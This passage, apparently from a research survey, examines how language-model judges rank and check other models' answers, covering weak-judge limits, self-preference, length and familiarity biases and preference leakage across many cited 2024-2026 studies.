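A judge's rankings can also be consistent but wrong. *SEAL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used language-model judges to re-rank eight nearly tied models on each of four saturated benchmarks. It ran a knockout tournament instead of comparing every pair, which cut the number of calls to the judge by more than half. The two methods produced similar rankings, with correlations between 0.83 and 1.00. However, both relied on language-model judges, so this agreement shows only that the tournament reproduces the ranking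 from all pairs. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the ranking from all pairs correlated at −0.57 with the ranking by the benchmark's own scores. Those scores were so close that the negative correlation may be mostly noise, and the experiment had no other check on which ranking was right.

### How many known answers a weaker judge is worth

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a new model is right. Experts have checked 1,000 of its answers, and a judge has checked those and another 100,000. The judge accepts 80% of the answers in both sets, but the experts found only 75% of the 1,000 correct. The developer can subtract the five-point difference and estimate that the model is right 75% of the time, a correction statisticians call debiasing. The correction is uncertain because it rests on only 1,000 answers, and more verdicts from the judge cannot remove that uncertainty.

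Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out how much the judge can help. Score each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and score the judge's verdict in the same way. Let ρ be the correlation between the two scores. They proved that no debiasing method can make the experts' labels worth more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times their number. They then considered a judge weaker than the model, meaning that the judge is right about the model's answers no more often than the model is right about the questions. As long as the judge is right at least half the time, ρ² cannot exceed one half. The factor is then at most 2, so 1,000 labels are worth at most 2,000, even with an unlimited supply of verdicts.

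An example shows why the limit is so low. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge rejects 50 of the correct answers and accepts 50 of the incorrect ones. The judge is 90% accurate, but half of the 100 answers it rejects are correct, so the developer can't tell whether a rejected answer is wrong. Here ρ² is about 0.2, so 1,000 labels are worth about 1,250.

The result applies to methods that are free of systematic error, use randomly sampled answers and assume nothing about how the judge's mistakes relate to the questions. It also assumes that the judge is less accurate at judging answers than the model is at producing them. This may not hold, even for a less capable judge, if judging is much easier than answering. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge making half as many mistakes as the model could raise the factor to 4. But in tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, the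 factor stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

They also describe a case in which a weaker judge reverses a ranking. Suppose an evaluator uses a judge's answers to 100 yes-or-no questions as the answer key, and 80 of those answers are right. Model A gets the same 80 questions right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. Model A matches the key on those 80 and on the 15 that both it and the judge get wrong, so it scores 95. Model B matches the key on the 80 and on only 5 more, so it scores 85. The better model scores lower because every question it gets right and the judge gets wrong is counted as an error.

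Real cases are usually less extreme. Llama 3 70B's answers on MMLU were 79% accurate, but using them as the key for ten leading models changed the ranking a great deal without fully reversing it. High agreement with experts doesn't prevent ranking errors either. A judge that agrees with the truth 85% of the time could still overstate one model's score by up to 15 points and understate another's by as much, so without further assumptions, its verdicts can reliably order only models more than 30 points apart.

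These results are consistent with the successful rankings in coding and cybersecurity because the two methods rely on different assumptions and data. Dorner and colleagues assume nothing about how a judge's bias changes from one model to the next, so they must measure it for each new model using labelled answers from that model. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* uses no labels from the new model and instead assumes that verdicts relate to capability in the same way for the target models as for the reference models. If that assumption holds, labels collected for old models help to estimate a new model's capability, which the theorem does not rule out. The assumption failed for the first reasoning models. In such cases the estimate can be badly wrong, and there are no labels from the new model to correct it.

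Ranking models is also easier than measuring how accurate each one is. A judge that favours the stronger of two models in 55% of comparisons could rank them correctly while giving little idea of how many questions either gets right. So a weaker judge can often help identify a stronger model, but this does not mean that it can replace ground truth for measuring accuracy.

### Judges facing newer models

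A model trained specifically to judge other models' answers may lose accuracy as those models improve. To measure this, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, divided nine models into a weaker group and a stronger group. On DeepScaleR, a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, the weaker models solved 17% to 26% at the first attempt and the stronger ones solved 42% to 50%. They then trained three models as judges, each by three methods, on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model.

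All nine judges trained on the weaker group's answers were less accurate when they assessed the stronger group's, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points on new mathematics problems. Part of the drop could be because the stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. But the judges' training also mattered, since judges trained on the stronger group's answers did better on the same test than those trained on the weaker group's in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

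Developers may not need to train a new judge from scratch for each generation of models. For one of the training methods, Singh and colleagues trained the old judges further on the stronger group's answers. The drop in the judges' accuracy between weaker and stronger models then shrank from 5.5 points to 2.9 for the judge built on Llama 3.1 8B, and to less than a point for the other two. This training used known correct answers, though, so it doesn't show that a judge can keep up without them.

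Nearly all the judges also did worse on unfamiliar questions than on new answers to questions from their training data, by up to 10.2 points. Some of a trained judge's skill therefore seems to be knowledge of particular problems, which would not help it with the harder problems that become worth asking as models get stronger.

Because both answers in each pair came from one model, these judges could not succeed by recognising the stronger model. *JudgeBench* takes the same precaution, using 350 pairs of answers by GPT-4o, one correct and one incorrect, on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. A judge sees each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong, so a judge that guessed independently each time would score 25% rather than 50%.

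Newer judges do much better than GPT-4o, which scored 57%. By early 2025, the reasoning model o3-mini scored 81% at its highest setting and judged every coding pair correctly, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 73%. Both models are now old too. Training also helps small judges. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to score answers reached 62%, above GPT-4o, while the ordinary version scored 41%. So with suitable training data, a small model can learn to judge the answers of a more capable one.

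*JudgeBench* also asked four models to solve the problems themselves. Overall, the models judged about as well as they solved. GPT-4o solved 55% of the problems and judged 57% of the pairs correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64% to 65% on both tasks. The two scores differed much more within individual subjects. GPT-4o was better at judging than solving in mathematics (75% against 59%) but worse in coding (60% against 74%), and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the coding problems but judged only 64% of the coding pairs correctly. The percentages are not strictly comparable, since a judge has only two answers to choose from. Still, they suggest that Dorner's assumption that judging is no easier than answering was more realistic for code than for mathematics, at least for models of that period.

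In a further test, the researchers built 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude scored only 45% on these pairs, compared with 64% on GPT-4o's. GPT-4o, the weaker judge on the original test, did better than Claude on Claude's pairs, scoring 54%. The choice of questions partly explains this. The researchers kept only questions that Claude answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others, so every pair concerned a problem that was difficult for Claude.

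## Comparisons that include the judge's own answer

Preferring a stronger model's answer to its own is harder for a judge than ranking two other models. Suppose a model calculates that a journey takes 90 minutes, when the right answer is 70. If it compares its answer with a stronger model's, it may repeat the mistake while checking and conclude that the right answer is wrong. When it compares two other models' answers, the mistake misleads it only if one of them is also 90. The argument for self-improvement depends on the harder case, because premise 3 concerns information about quality that the judge's own answers do not reflect.

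Self-preference is a judge's tendency to choose its own answers over others'. It can be justified, since a model that solves 90 problems out of 100 should usually prefer its answers to those of a model that solves 40. Chen and colleagues call self-preference legitimate when the judge's answer is right and the other is wrong, and harmful in the reverse case. Telling the two apart requires ground truth, which most earlier studies lacked because they used conversations or summaries.

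### A test with known answers

Chen and colleagues tested 11 judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. The tasks were 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 questions from MMLU, and a set of programming problems with test suites (MBPP+). The judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, without model names, and replied with a single token for A, B or a tie.

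Models that were better at solving problems were also better at judging answers. On pairs with exactly one right answer, a model's accuracy as a judge correlated with its accuracy as a solver at 0.795 in mathematics, 0.708 on MMLU and 0.899 in code. Better solvers also chose their own answers more often, and those answers were usually right. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer on such pairs in MATH500, that answer was correct 96.57% of the time (the paper's appendix gives 97.3%). But when Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and its opponent was right, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time.

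Both figures can be true because they are percentages of different totals. Suppose the judge alone is right on 200 questions and its opponent alone is right on 8. The judge chooses its own answer on 195 of the 200 and on 7 of the 8. Of its 202 verdicts in its own favour, 195 (97%) are legitimate. But on the 8 questions where it should have chosen the other answer, it chose its own 7 times (88%).

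The first figure looks good mainly because the opponent is weak. If the opponent were the stronger model, with 200 questions that only it got right and 8 that only the judge got right, the same habits would lead the judge to pick its own answer about 183 times, and only about 8 of those picks would be correct.

How often the judges chose their own wrong answers varied with the opponent. The 86% for Qwen2.5-72B is an unweighted average over seven opponents. It chose its own wrong answer every time against the five weaker opponents, but 50% of the time against Mistral Small and 53% against GPT-4o. The weaker opponents rarely solved a problem that Qwen2.5-72B had missed, so the 100% rates probably rest on very few cases. A weak model's occasional right answer may also come with poor working, which gives a judge some reason to distrust it.

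The comparisons with GPT-4o, the strongest opponent, are the most relevant to the first premise. The table gives Chen and colleagues' figures for how often a judge chose its own wrong answer over GPT-4o's right one.

| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ (code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.2% | 37.8% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.0% | 12.0% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.9% | 26.1% | 22.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.3% | 13.5% | 26.8% |
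| Qwen2.5 72B | 53.3% | 20.7% | 57.9% |

Whether a weak judge prefers the stronger model's right answers seems to depend heavily on the task. When only one answer in a pair was right, Llama 3.1 8B identified it 75.6% of the time on MMLU but 32.9% on code.

Even Llama 3.1 8B's success on MMLU may owe little to checking the answers. It chose its own answer in only 2.6% of its MMLU comparisons with GPT-4o. When it did so and exactly one of the two answers was right, its own was right only 16.7% of the time. It seems to have deferred to GPT-4o with little ability to tell when its own answer was right.

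The judges in these tests gave their verdicts immediately, but Chen and colleagues also had five of them write out their reasoning first, which lets a judge rework the problem and find its mistake. On MATH500, this reduced the rate at which Qwen2.5 7B chose its own wrong answer from 56.9% to 19.3%, and Qwen2.5 32B's rate from 71.0% to 56.2%. For versions of these models trained to reason longer, the rates were 17.0% and 34.6%. The benefit was smaller on MMLU, where Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell from 48.1% to 41.2% with ordinary reasoning and 40.2% with longer reasoning. The long-reasoning versions are different models and get different questions wrong, so the extra reasoning may not explain all of the further drop.

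### Hard questions or favouritism

Harmful self-preference can occur only on questions that the judge got wrong. The judge might also misjudge answers to these questions because the questions are too hard for it, whoever wrote the answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this explanation by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question.

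They started with a question that the judge got wrong and an opponent got right, and measured the probability that the judge would choose its own answer. Then they substituted a third model's wrong answer for the judge's, kept the opponent's answer the same, and measured the probability again. The difference is

extra preference for its own answer = P(judge chooses its own wrong answer) − P(judge chooses another model's wrong answer).

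If the judge is merely confused by the question, the two probabilities should be about equal. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer with an average probability of 54.1%, and the difference was 20.0 points, which implies a probability of about 34% for another model's wrong answer. The 54.1% figure is lower than 86% partly because Roytburg and colleagues averaged probabilities instead of counting verdicts. The comparison used only 20 questions, so the exact size of the remaining bias is uncertain.

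Roytburg and colleagues applied this baseline to four earlier sets of experiments, including those of Chen and colleagues, totalling 37,448 queries. On average, the baseline removed 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and only about half of the original findings remained statistically significant. On MATH500, the bias remained significant for only two of the 11 judges.

More of the bias remained on MMLU, where it was still significant for seven of the 11 judges. Among the Qwen2.5 models, it grew steadily with size, from 2.8 points for the 3B model to 19.3 points for the 72B model. So larger judges seem to favour their own answers somewhat, although the bias is much smaller than it appears in the raw figures.

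When Roytburg and colleagues let judges reason before giving a verdict, the judges' preference for their own answers beyond the baseline fell in some cases but rose in others, especially for Qwen models and on MMLU. Reasoning may therefore not be a reliable remedy. It may make a judge better at hard questions in general without reducing its bias toward its own answers.

One worry about the method is that the substitute answer may be more obviously wrong than the judge's own. Roytburg and colleagues found that the judges and the models supplying the substitutes had similar win rates overall. This makes a large mismatch less likely, but one could still occur on a particular question.

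The method could also hide one kind of bias. If the judge and the third model both give 90 minutes as the journey time, the judge may favour 90 in both tests because it matches its own answer, and the subtraction removes this preference. What remains is the judge's preference for an answer because it wrote it. That is the right measure for studying favouritism, but both kinds of preference matter for the first premise, because in either case the judge rejects the stronger model's right answer.

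### Newer judges

Chen and colleagues tested only judges from 2024, which much stronger models have since replaced. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 620 clinical questions from practising doctors in the United States. Each model answered every question and then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written which. The researchers compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

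All eight judges, including those whose answers were among the weakest, ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. Naming the author of each answer reduced this bias by 0.094 places. The bias was also smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, when the judges ranked conversations with simulated patients.

A weak judge with a bias of this size can still prefer stronger models. If the other judges rank its answer sixth on average, the average bias would lead it to rank that answer between fourth and fifth, still below three or four others.

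Ansari and colleagues had no answer key, so they could not say how much of this self-preference was harmful. Their measure may also count a difference in taste as self-preference. A model that prefers brief answers will tend to write them, so it may rank its own answers higher than other judges do even if it does not recognise them as its own.

Results from other recent tests are less uniform. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated as almost equal in quality. They compared how often a judge chose its own answer with a baseline from pairs that did not include that answer. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them (Claude Sonnet 4.5 most of all), and three were close to neutral. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how safely models respond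 to children, leading models showed no strong tendency to judge models from their own families more leniently.

Whether current models favour or disfavour their own answers therefore seems to depend on the model, the task and the measure. None of these three tests used ground truth, so they cannot show whether harmful self-preference has declined since 2024.

### Whether judges recognise their own text

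A judge could favour its own answers because it recognises them. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) looked for such a link in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, using news summaries by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and people. They showed each model two summaries and asked either which was better or which it had written. Recognition here means only picking out the right text, and does not imply that a model has any idea of itself.

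GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama 2 could not distinguish its summaries from those of the stronger GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 struggled to distinguish its own from GPT-4's. This is mildly encouraging for the first premise, since a weak judge that cannot recognise its own answer cannot favour it for being its own.

Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using 500 articles. Both reached over 90% accuracy, and the better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more it preferred them. The researchers acknowledge that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference. In another test, they swapped the labels showing who had written each summary. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary falsely labelled as theirs.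 The labels made no clear difference on the other set, or for Llama 2 on either set.

The original finding of self-preference in these summaries also looks weaker now. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their baseline, with GPT-5.2 judging which summaries were better, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own inferior summaries about 18 to 23 percentage points less often than they chose other models' inferior summaries.

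Later evidence on recognition is mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one study in which some models recognised their own text more often than chance, and another in which models asked to find their own answer chose the one that seemed best. The second result would also explain a correlation between recognition and preference, but with preference causing the apparent recognition. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models whether they had written a given text, and also which of the ten had written it. It concluded that they could not recognise their own work.

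A model may respond differently to its own text even when it cannot say that the text is its own. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that a model's next-token probabilities were more concentrated when it read its own text than when it read another model's, even when the researchers had told all the models to write as pirates or as scientists. This does not show that the difference changes the model's verdicts.

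### Disguising who wrote the answer

If judges favour their own answers because they recognise them, disguising the answers should reduce the bias. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) tested this with 2,086 multiple-choice questions about long passages, mostly from stories and magazine articles. Each model chose an option and gave a short reason, and five judges then compared their own answers with the other models'. Mahbub and Feng kept only pairs in which exactly one answer was right, and discarded verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.

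DeepSeek-V3 gave itself a win rate of 73%, but its true win rate was 66%. The weaker judges underestimated their own win rates. On questions where the judge was wrong and the other model was right, the judge was more likely to prefer its own answer if it identified that answer as its own (a correlation of 0.63).

Mahbub and Feng then had another model replace two words in each judge's answer with synonyms. This made the judges worse at recognising their own answers and less likely to prefer the incorrect ones. The change had much less effect on judges that had not written the answer, and people saw no difference in quality between the original and altered answers. This suggests that the judges were responding to the loss of familiar wording rather than a drop in quality.

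The improvement was modest for four additional judges from 2025. On the questions that the judge had got wrong and the other model had got right, two synonyms raised the accuracy of its verdicts as follows:

| Judge | Original answer | Two words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.3% | 31.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% |

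Even with the disguise, three of the four chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time, which is worse than guessing. These tests have ground truth and use newer models than those Chen and colleagues tested, so they are better evidence that harmful choices persist. But they lack the baseline that Roytburg and colleagues introduced, so they do not separate favouritism from the difficulty of the questions.

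Recognition cannot be the whole explanation. When asked which answer it had written, Mistral Small was right only 8.3% of the time, yet it had the lowest accuracy of the four models with the original answers.

Mahbub and Feng tried a stronger disguise by having each judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers would be in the judge's own style. The judges became better at identifying their own answers and more likely to prefer them when those answers were wrong, although Mahbub and Feng had expected self-preference to fall further. With the difference in style removed, the judges apparently relied on which answer they agreed with.

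To compare the effects of style and agreement, the researchers also paired each model's chosen option with a reason written by the other model. The three stronger judges chose the other model's correct option more often when they had written the reason for it, which suggests that familiar wording could sometimes outweigh their original choice.

Rewording the judge's own answer can remove familiar phrasing, but it doesn't change the judge's belief that a wrong answer is right. Removing all of the judge's beliefs about which answers are right would be undesirable, because it also relies on them to recognise right answers.

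### Where the stronger model has most to teach

The judge can learn most from the stronger model on questions that the judge gets wrong. Its verdicts are also generally least reliable on these questions, because the question may be too hard for it, or it may repeat its own mistake or favour its own wording. A judge could therefore prefer the stronger model overall while rejecting many of the stronger model's most useful answers.

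Suppose a judge and a stronger model answer the same 100 questions. Both are right on 50, both are wrong on 15, only the stronger model is right on 30, and only the judge is right on 5. On the 65 questions where both are right or both are wrong, the judge chooses the stronger model's answer 42 times. It also chooses that model's answer on 9 of the 30 questions where only the stronger model is right, and on none of the 5 where only the judge is right. The stronger model therefore wins 51 of the 100 comparisons, even though the judge chose its own wrong answer on 21 of the 30 questions where it had the most to learn.

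A win rate above 50% is therefore weak evidence for the argument. To support premise 3, the judge would need to choose the stronger model's answer when only that answer is right, and its own when only its own is right. A judge that always deferred to the stronger model, as Llama 3.1 8B nearly did on MMLU, would meet only the first condition.

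## Other reasons a judge may prefer the stronger model

The second premise is that a judge prefers a stronger model's answers because of what makes that model stronger, such as correct reasoning. But the judge might prefer them for traits that merely accompany strength, such as length or a familiar style. The difference matters most when the stronger model is wrong and the weaker one is right, because only a judge that follows the reasoning should then choose the weaker model's answer.

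### When the stronger model is wrong

*From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) examined such cases with eight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered 1,319 school mathematics problems (GSM8K), 254 multiple-choice questions (AQUA-RAT) and 1,516 competition problems (MATH). Each model then judged pairs of answers from every pairing of the eight, including two answers from the same model, and saw each pair in both orders. A judge could mark the first answer, the second, both or neither as correct.

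On pairs with exactly one correct answer, Llama 3.1 70B gave the correct verdict 66% to 78% of the time, depending on the problem set, but its accuracy depended heavily on which model was right. Its verdict was correct in 94.6% of cases when the much stronger Qwen 2.5 14B was right on a MATH problem and Gemma 2 2B was wrong, but in only 15% when Gemma was right on a GSM8K problem and Qwen was wrong. For the four largest judges, the gap in overall ability between the two models accounted for more than 78% of the variation in accuracy on such pairs. Stephan and colleagues concluded that judges favour stronger models even when the stronger model's answer is wrong.

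The lowest figures look worse than they are. The 15% comes from only 20 cases, and calling both answers correct also counts as an error, so the judge did not necessarily choose Qwen's answer in the other 85%. Some of the weak models' right answers may also have come with poor working.

The judges ranked models very well. The large ones chose the better model's answers more often in essentially every pairing, and the small ones did so in over 90% of pairings. But using a judge to choose between individual answers was little more accurate than always taking the better model's answer. Stephan and colleagues report an average gain for two of the large judges, 0.3 percentage points for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.9 points for Qwen 2.5 14B.

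In the earlier example of models X and Y, a judge can be accurate and still add almost nothing. X alone was right on 36 questions and Y alone on 6. Suppose a judge chooses X's answer on 32 of the 36 and Y's on 4 of the 6. It is right on 36 of the 42 questions, or 86%, but always using X's answer would give the same score. To do better, the judge must accept more of Y's correct answers than it rejects of X's. The small gains are therefore compatible with some real ability to check answers.

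Comparing two answers from the same model is a cleaner test. When both answers came from Qwen 2.5 72B and only one was right, Llama 3.1 70B gave the correct verdict in 49.5% of 206 MATH cases, compared with an average of 72% over all pairings. The drop may be partly because the problems Qwen sometimes got wrong were hard. These judges are old, and reasoning models have since done much better on the same-model pairs in *JudgeBench*.

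The closest newer test seems to be *Variation in Verification* (2025), which had 15 models check answers from 15 models. It found that how well the checkers detected errors varied with the strength of the model that wrote the answer, and the pattern also held for reasoning models. Weak models more often made obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves, which made their wrong answers easier to reject. So a judge may accept a strong model's wrong answer because the mistake is hard to find, even if the judge has no general bias towards strong models. This supports part of the 2024 result but suggests a different cause.

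### Length, formatting and tone

Stephan and colleagues suspected that stronger models write more convincingly. To test whether surface features influenced the judges, they trained simple classifiers to predict verdicts from either the words in the two answers or their sequences of parts of speech. The classifiers predicted about 70% to 75% of verdicts correctly. But the judges replied "both correct" in 50% to 55% of cases, so always predicting that reply would be right at least half the time. The words in an answer also reveal the topic, and perhaps the difficulty, of the question, so this result does not show that the judges ignored the reasoning.

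The effect of length is easier to isolate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) studied a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 requests with standard answers that GPT-4 Turbo wrote itself. They had GPT-4 Turbo write new answers, and its win rate against its standard answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible. The same model wrote both sets of new answers, so a difference in model strength can't explain the gap.

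They then estimated what each model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the opponent's. Their formula was

log-odds of a win = *m* + φ × tanh(*d*) + *q*.

Here *m* is the overall difference between the two models, *d* is the difference in length between their answers in standard deviations, φ is the effect of length on the verdicts, and *q* adjusts for the difficulty of the request. The tanh function levels off, so extra length matters less once one answer is much longer than the other. Setting *d* to zero gives the length-controlled win rate. For example, if *m* is 0.2, φ is 0.8, *q* is zero and the model's answers are one standard deviation longer, the correction lowers its win rate from 69% to 55%.

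With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, the correlation between the benchmark's ranking and public votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase could be due to chance. So length strongly affected individual win rates but did not explain most of the ranking. The correction is imperfect because extra length may contain useful information, and the public may also favour long answers.

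Surface features mislead judges most when they favour the worse answer. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 open models on LLMBar, which includes pairs where the worse answer looks better. On these pairs, the judges agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. On the easy pairs, the median judge scored 89%.

The judges contained better information than their verdicts reflected. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a small classifier to predict the human label from a judge's activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. It averaged 84.6% on the misleading pairs. After they removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, it still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they shuffled the labels. This gives some support to premise 3, but the classifier needed human labels to extract the information. On *JudgeBench*,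 where the issue is correctness, it scored 54.8%, almost the same as the judges' ordinary verdicts (54.5%).

Many newer judges are less easily misled by presentation. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on pairs of answers in which one answer contained a planted error. One test padded the wrong answer to about twice its length, and a judge passed only if it chose the right answer both with and without the padding. On the full set of pairs, most judges scored above 90% on most of the tests. On 245 harder items, the best and worst judges differed by 74.1 points on the length test. That gap is probably larger than it would be on typical pairs, because the researchers selected items that at least one judge had failed.

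A confident tone could influence judges in the same way, but these experiments do not separate it from other features of style.

### Familiar text

A judge may favour an answer because its wording is familiar. Researchers measure familiarity with perplexity, which for a text of *n* tokens is

exp(−(1/*n*) × the sum of log *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gives to the *i*th token. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means more familiar text.

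*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared models' verdicts with people's votes on Chatbot Arena conversations. The researchers grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and checked how often the model and the people chose each answer. Four of the six models favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For most of the models, the pattern was similar whether or not the judge had written one of the answers. These were small, early models, and the researchers could not measure perplexity for GPT-4.

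A model usually finds its own text most familiar, so a weak judge that relies on familiarity should favour models that write as it does rather than stronger ones. It might still favour a stronger model if that model's clear, standard wording is more probable to the judge than a weaker model's muddled wording. Researchers could test this by comparing answers that the judge assigns equal perplexity. If familiarity is the whole explanation, the preference should disappear.

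Some newer studies have made similar comparisons for other biases. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a judge compared answers in English and Chinese, among other combinations. The difference in perplexity correlated with the judge's preference at only about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation. The judge still favoured English when the difference in perplexity was held fixed. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) looked at the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity for each judge. Judges still favoured their own answers there, clearly on programming tasks (a ratio of 1.48, where 1 means no self-preference) but barely on health questions (1.03). Familiarity therefore seems to explain at most part of these biases.

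### Shared training data

Developers often train one model on another's answers, and the two models may then prefer similar answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preference Leakage* with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against one another.

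The leakage score measures how much judges favour their own students. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 20% above the average. The leakage score is the mean of this percentage excess for the two judges.

With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series as the teachers, and to 2.8% when they were from older series by the same developers. Training the students on the teachers' preferences between answers, rather than on answers the teachers had written, gave a score of only 5.2%.

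The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to tell three students' answers apart was right 82% of the time, so the answers carried traces of the students' teachers. In a follow-up test, Li, Sun and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style. This reduced the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. The bias was smallest on mathematics and other questions with definite answers.

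In these experiments, the judge was the teacher and the answers came from weaker students. For this influence to explain premise 1, a weak judge would instead have to learn from a stronger model and then prefer that model's answers. That is plausible, but these experiments did not test it. Researchers could do so by giving the judge answers from two equally strong models, only one of which had supplied the judge's training data, and checking whether an unrelated judge has the same preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites a study in which judges favoured models from their own family even after the researchers adjusted for answer quality.

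### Solving the problem again

A judge could solve the problem itself and choose the answer that matches its own. It would then prefer a stronger model because that model is right more often. Premise 2 would hold, since the verdict tracks correctness, but premise 3 would fail because the judge's information about quality would come entirely from answers it could already produce.

Such a judge can choose the right answer more often than it can produce one. Suppose each pair has exactly one right answer, and the judge solves 40% of the problems itself, reaches the same wrong answer as the one in the pair on 10%, and matches neither answer on the other 50%. If it guesses when neither matches, it chooses correctly 65% of the time (the 40% it solves plus half of the 50% it guesses). It does better than guessing only because of the 40% it can solve.

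Stephan and colleagues tested something close to this by having the judge answer the problem itself, then taking the majority answer from the judge and the two candidate models. On average, for all four large judges, the majority answer was at least as accurate as the one the judge chose when asked for a verdict, so their verdicts were no more useful than another attempt at the problem.

Other findings fit this explanation. Chen and colleagues found that better solvers were better judges. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. A judge might therefore choose a stronger model's wrong answer because the judge makes the same mistake.

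Judges may reach many verdicts on problems with a single final answer by solving the problem themselves and checking which answer matches theirs, but this can't be the whole explanation. The judges in Remeli and Hardt's comparisons tended to prefer the more accurate model even when both answers were right. The model in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* often recognised the better answer on queries that it could not resolve unaided. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* also reports that judges apply different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question, whereas a judge that always compared answers with its own solution should be more consistent.

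### What capable models sound like

A judge may have learned how capable models usually write, for example that they derive results, consider objections and check their work. It could then identify the stronger model without determining whether a particular answer is correct.

Relying on this picture could even make the judge more accurate. In the earlier example, a judge whose own checks are right 75% of the time would do better to ignore them and always choose X's answer. Training that rewards correct verdicts on such pairs could therefore teach a judge to use this shortcut, which would not help it choose between two answers from X.

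Beliefs about who wrote an answer can change a judge's verdict. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labels naming the author shifted scores even when the text stayed the same, so familiarity with the wording cannot explain the shift. But in an ordinary comparison, without labels, a judge would have to infer the author from the text.

An outdated idea of what capable models are like could also explain why judges from late 2024 rated the first reasoning models far too low. The judges might instead have failed to understand what the new models were doing.

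Researchers could test this explanation more directly by swapping the styles of two models' answers while keeping the reasoning and mistakes unchanged. If the judge's preference follows the style rather than the better reasoning, it is relying on assumptions about the author instead of the quality of the answer. The swap would be difficult because some features of style are also part of the reasoning. For example, showing a derivation is typical of capable models, but it also lets the reader check the reasoning.

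### Why a useful cue can fail in training

Simple surface features do not fully explain the judges' success. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, predictions based on such features had more than three times the error of predictions based on the judges' comparisons. The judges' comparisons may still reflect subtler features of style that the researchers did not measure.

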